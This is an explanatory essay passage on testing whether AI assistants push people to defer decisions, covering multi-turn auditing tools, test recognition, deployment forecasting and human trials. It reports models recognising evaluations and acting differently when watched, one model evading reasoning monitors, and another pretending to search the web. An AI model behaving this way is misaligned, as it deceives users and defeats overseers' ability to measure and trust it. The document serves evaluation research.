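So far each test is a single question, but a person who dreads a medical screening may argue for ten minutes. Automated tools can imitate such people. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic's alignment team introduced in 2025. As *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains, it uses three models. An auditor invents a scenario and plays everything in it, including the user and any software. The target, the model being tested, responds, and a judge grades the whole conversation. To test deferral, the auditor might play a patient who accepts the advice to keep the appointment, then mentions a news story about blood tests, then says a friend's doctor told her not to bother.

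*AuditBench* (2026) ran 106 scenarios three times each, for up to 15 turns, which produced about 318 conversations per model. It then kept the 50 that the judge found most concerning or bizarre. Keeping only the worst sixth of conversations is useful for finding failures but gives a poor estimate of how often they occur.

Petri's auditor can normally also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. If each attempt has a 5% chance of making the assistant agree to skip the screening, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 40%. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switched this feature off to make measurement simpler, and a test of how often an assistant gives in should do the same.

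*When No Benchmark Exists* reports two findings by Petri's developers. Petri's scores change with the mix of scenarios, but comparisons between models remain informative, so it is safer to report that model A gives in more often than model B than to give each a score out of ten. The auditor's ability also limits what it can find, so a weak auditor may make a strong assistant look safe.

Petri is difficult to use for paired prompts mainly because its auditor improvises. It could argue better for AI than for fusion, and the target's answers would then differ for that reason. *Audit tools of the trade* finds that what an auditor elicits can also depend on the background material it receives. For the measured comparison, testers could instead write the user's five or six messages in advance and swap only the technology. These fixed messages will sometimes fit the assistant's replies badly, so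 it makes sense to explore with Petri first and then script the arguments that worked.

### Models that recognize tests

An assistant might be even-handed only when it thinks someone is checking. Nolan reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often tell when it was being tested, and newer models seem to be better at it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognized tests in 41.1% of its samples at high reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of these signs and was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, according to highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

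Test recognition could hide a bias almost completely. Suppose a model has a 10-point gap between AI and fusion in ordinary use but none when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of the prompts as tests. The measured gap would be 2 points. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes more generally that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how easily a model can recognize ordinary tests. They showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It correctly identified 98.9–100% of the tests and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

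A model can recognize a test when asked without thinking about it while answering. GPT-5.2 identified 99.9% of runs on a mathematics competition as tests, but its reasoning during those runs discussed how it was being overseen or graded only 1.5% of the time. In tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, its reasoning did so 62–76% of the time. OpenAI calls such reasoning metagaming, which is broader than recognizing a test. It would also include a model wondering whether its grader dislikes hype about AI.

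A deferral prompt with round numbers and an "independent panel" looks like a test. Testers could put the same facts into a budget memo with a few irrelevant pages and a spelling mistake, and ask the assistant to summarize the options. They should also have another model guess which prompts are tests, and publish its accuracy alongside the results. If the gap is much larger on the prompts that model took to be real, the average gap understates the problem.

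### Checking real conversations

The most realistic prompts are ones that people have already written. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Graders counted various kinds of misbehavior in these replies. The team used the counts to forecast how the model would behave after release, then compared the forecasts with what happened.

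Among kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. In the worst miss, the team predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 replies per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2.

A developer could search past conversations for ones in which the user suggests waiting for AI, and have the new model answer them. Replacing AI with another technology in the user's messages would turn each conversation into a pair. This method also covers long conversations, because the model sees all the earlier messages. But deferral proposals may be rare. If one in 100,000 conversations contained one, the roughly 1.3 million that the team analyzed would yield about 13.

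The team used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed identifying information before analysis and published only totals. A deferral test would need more care, because a patient's question includes medical details, and a sentence like "I run the energy ministry of a small island state" identifies the speaker without a name. A program could sort and grade the conversations so that no employee reads them, and the developer could withhold any figure based on only a few people.

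These protections also leave gaps. The team excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, which is probably where a civil servant would ask for help with a budget. Outsiders can't see the private data, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to its release. The team's estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat estimates are good enough for a rough check.

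### What people decide after the advice

All these tests measure what the assistant writes, but an answer that scores well might still give people the wrong idea. There is good reason to expect an assistant's answers to have some influence on people. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which chatbots often changed political opinions more than professional debaters paid to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measures how models influence users' views on 65 proposals, such as extending a tax credit for low-paid workers to more of the middle class. But people can change their opinion of a proposal without giving anything up, so a deferral trial should measure decisions.

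Donors are the easiest to study. Researchers could give each participant $50 to donate, either to bed nets now or to a fund that will spend the money on malaria in ten years. They would randomly assign participants to talk to the present assistant, talk to a retrained one or read a page of facts, and then record where each participant donates.

A trial with patients needs more people and more caution. If 10% of people skip their screening after using one assistant and 12% after using another, researchers need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having an assistant exaggerate AI's prospects to people due for a cancer test would be unethical. Researchers could instead compare the assistant that patients already use with one that the researchers expect to be better and, with the patients' consent, ask the clinic who attended.

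There are too few energy ministers for a trial, but civil servants could take part in a mock budget exercise. Each would get the same list of projects, consult an assistant, and write a recommendation. Researchers would look at which projects the civil servants cut, and whether they wrote about a 25% chance from the conversation as if it were a certainty.

In all three trials, some people should face a decision where waiting is better. Suppose a retrained assistant reduces the share of people who choose to wait from 40% to 25% when they are buying nets, where acting now is better, and from 70% to 55% when they are digitizing rainfall records, where waiting is better. The assistant has made people more likely to act in both cases, but no better at recognizing when they should wait.
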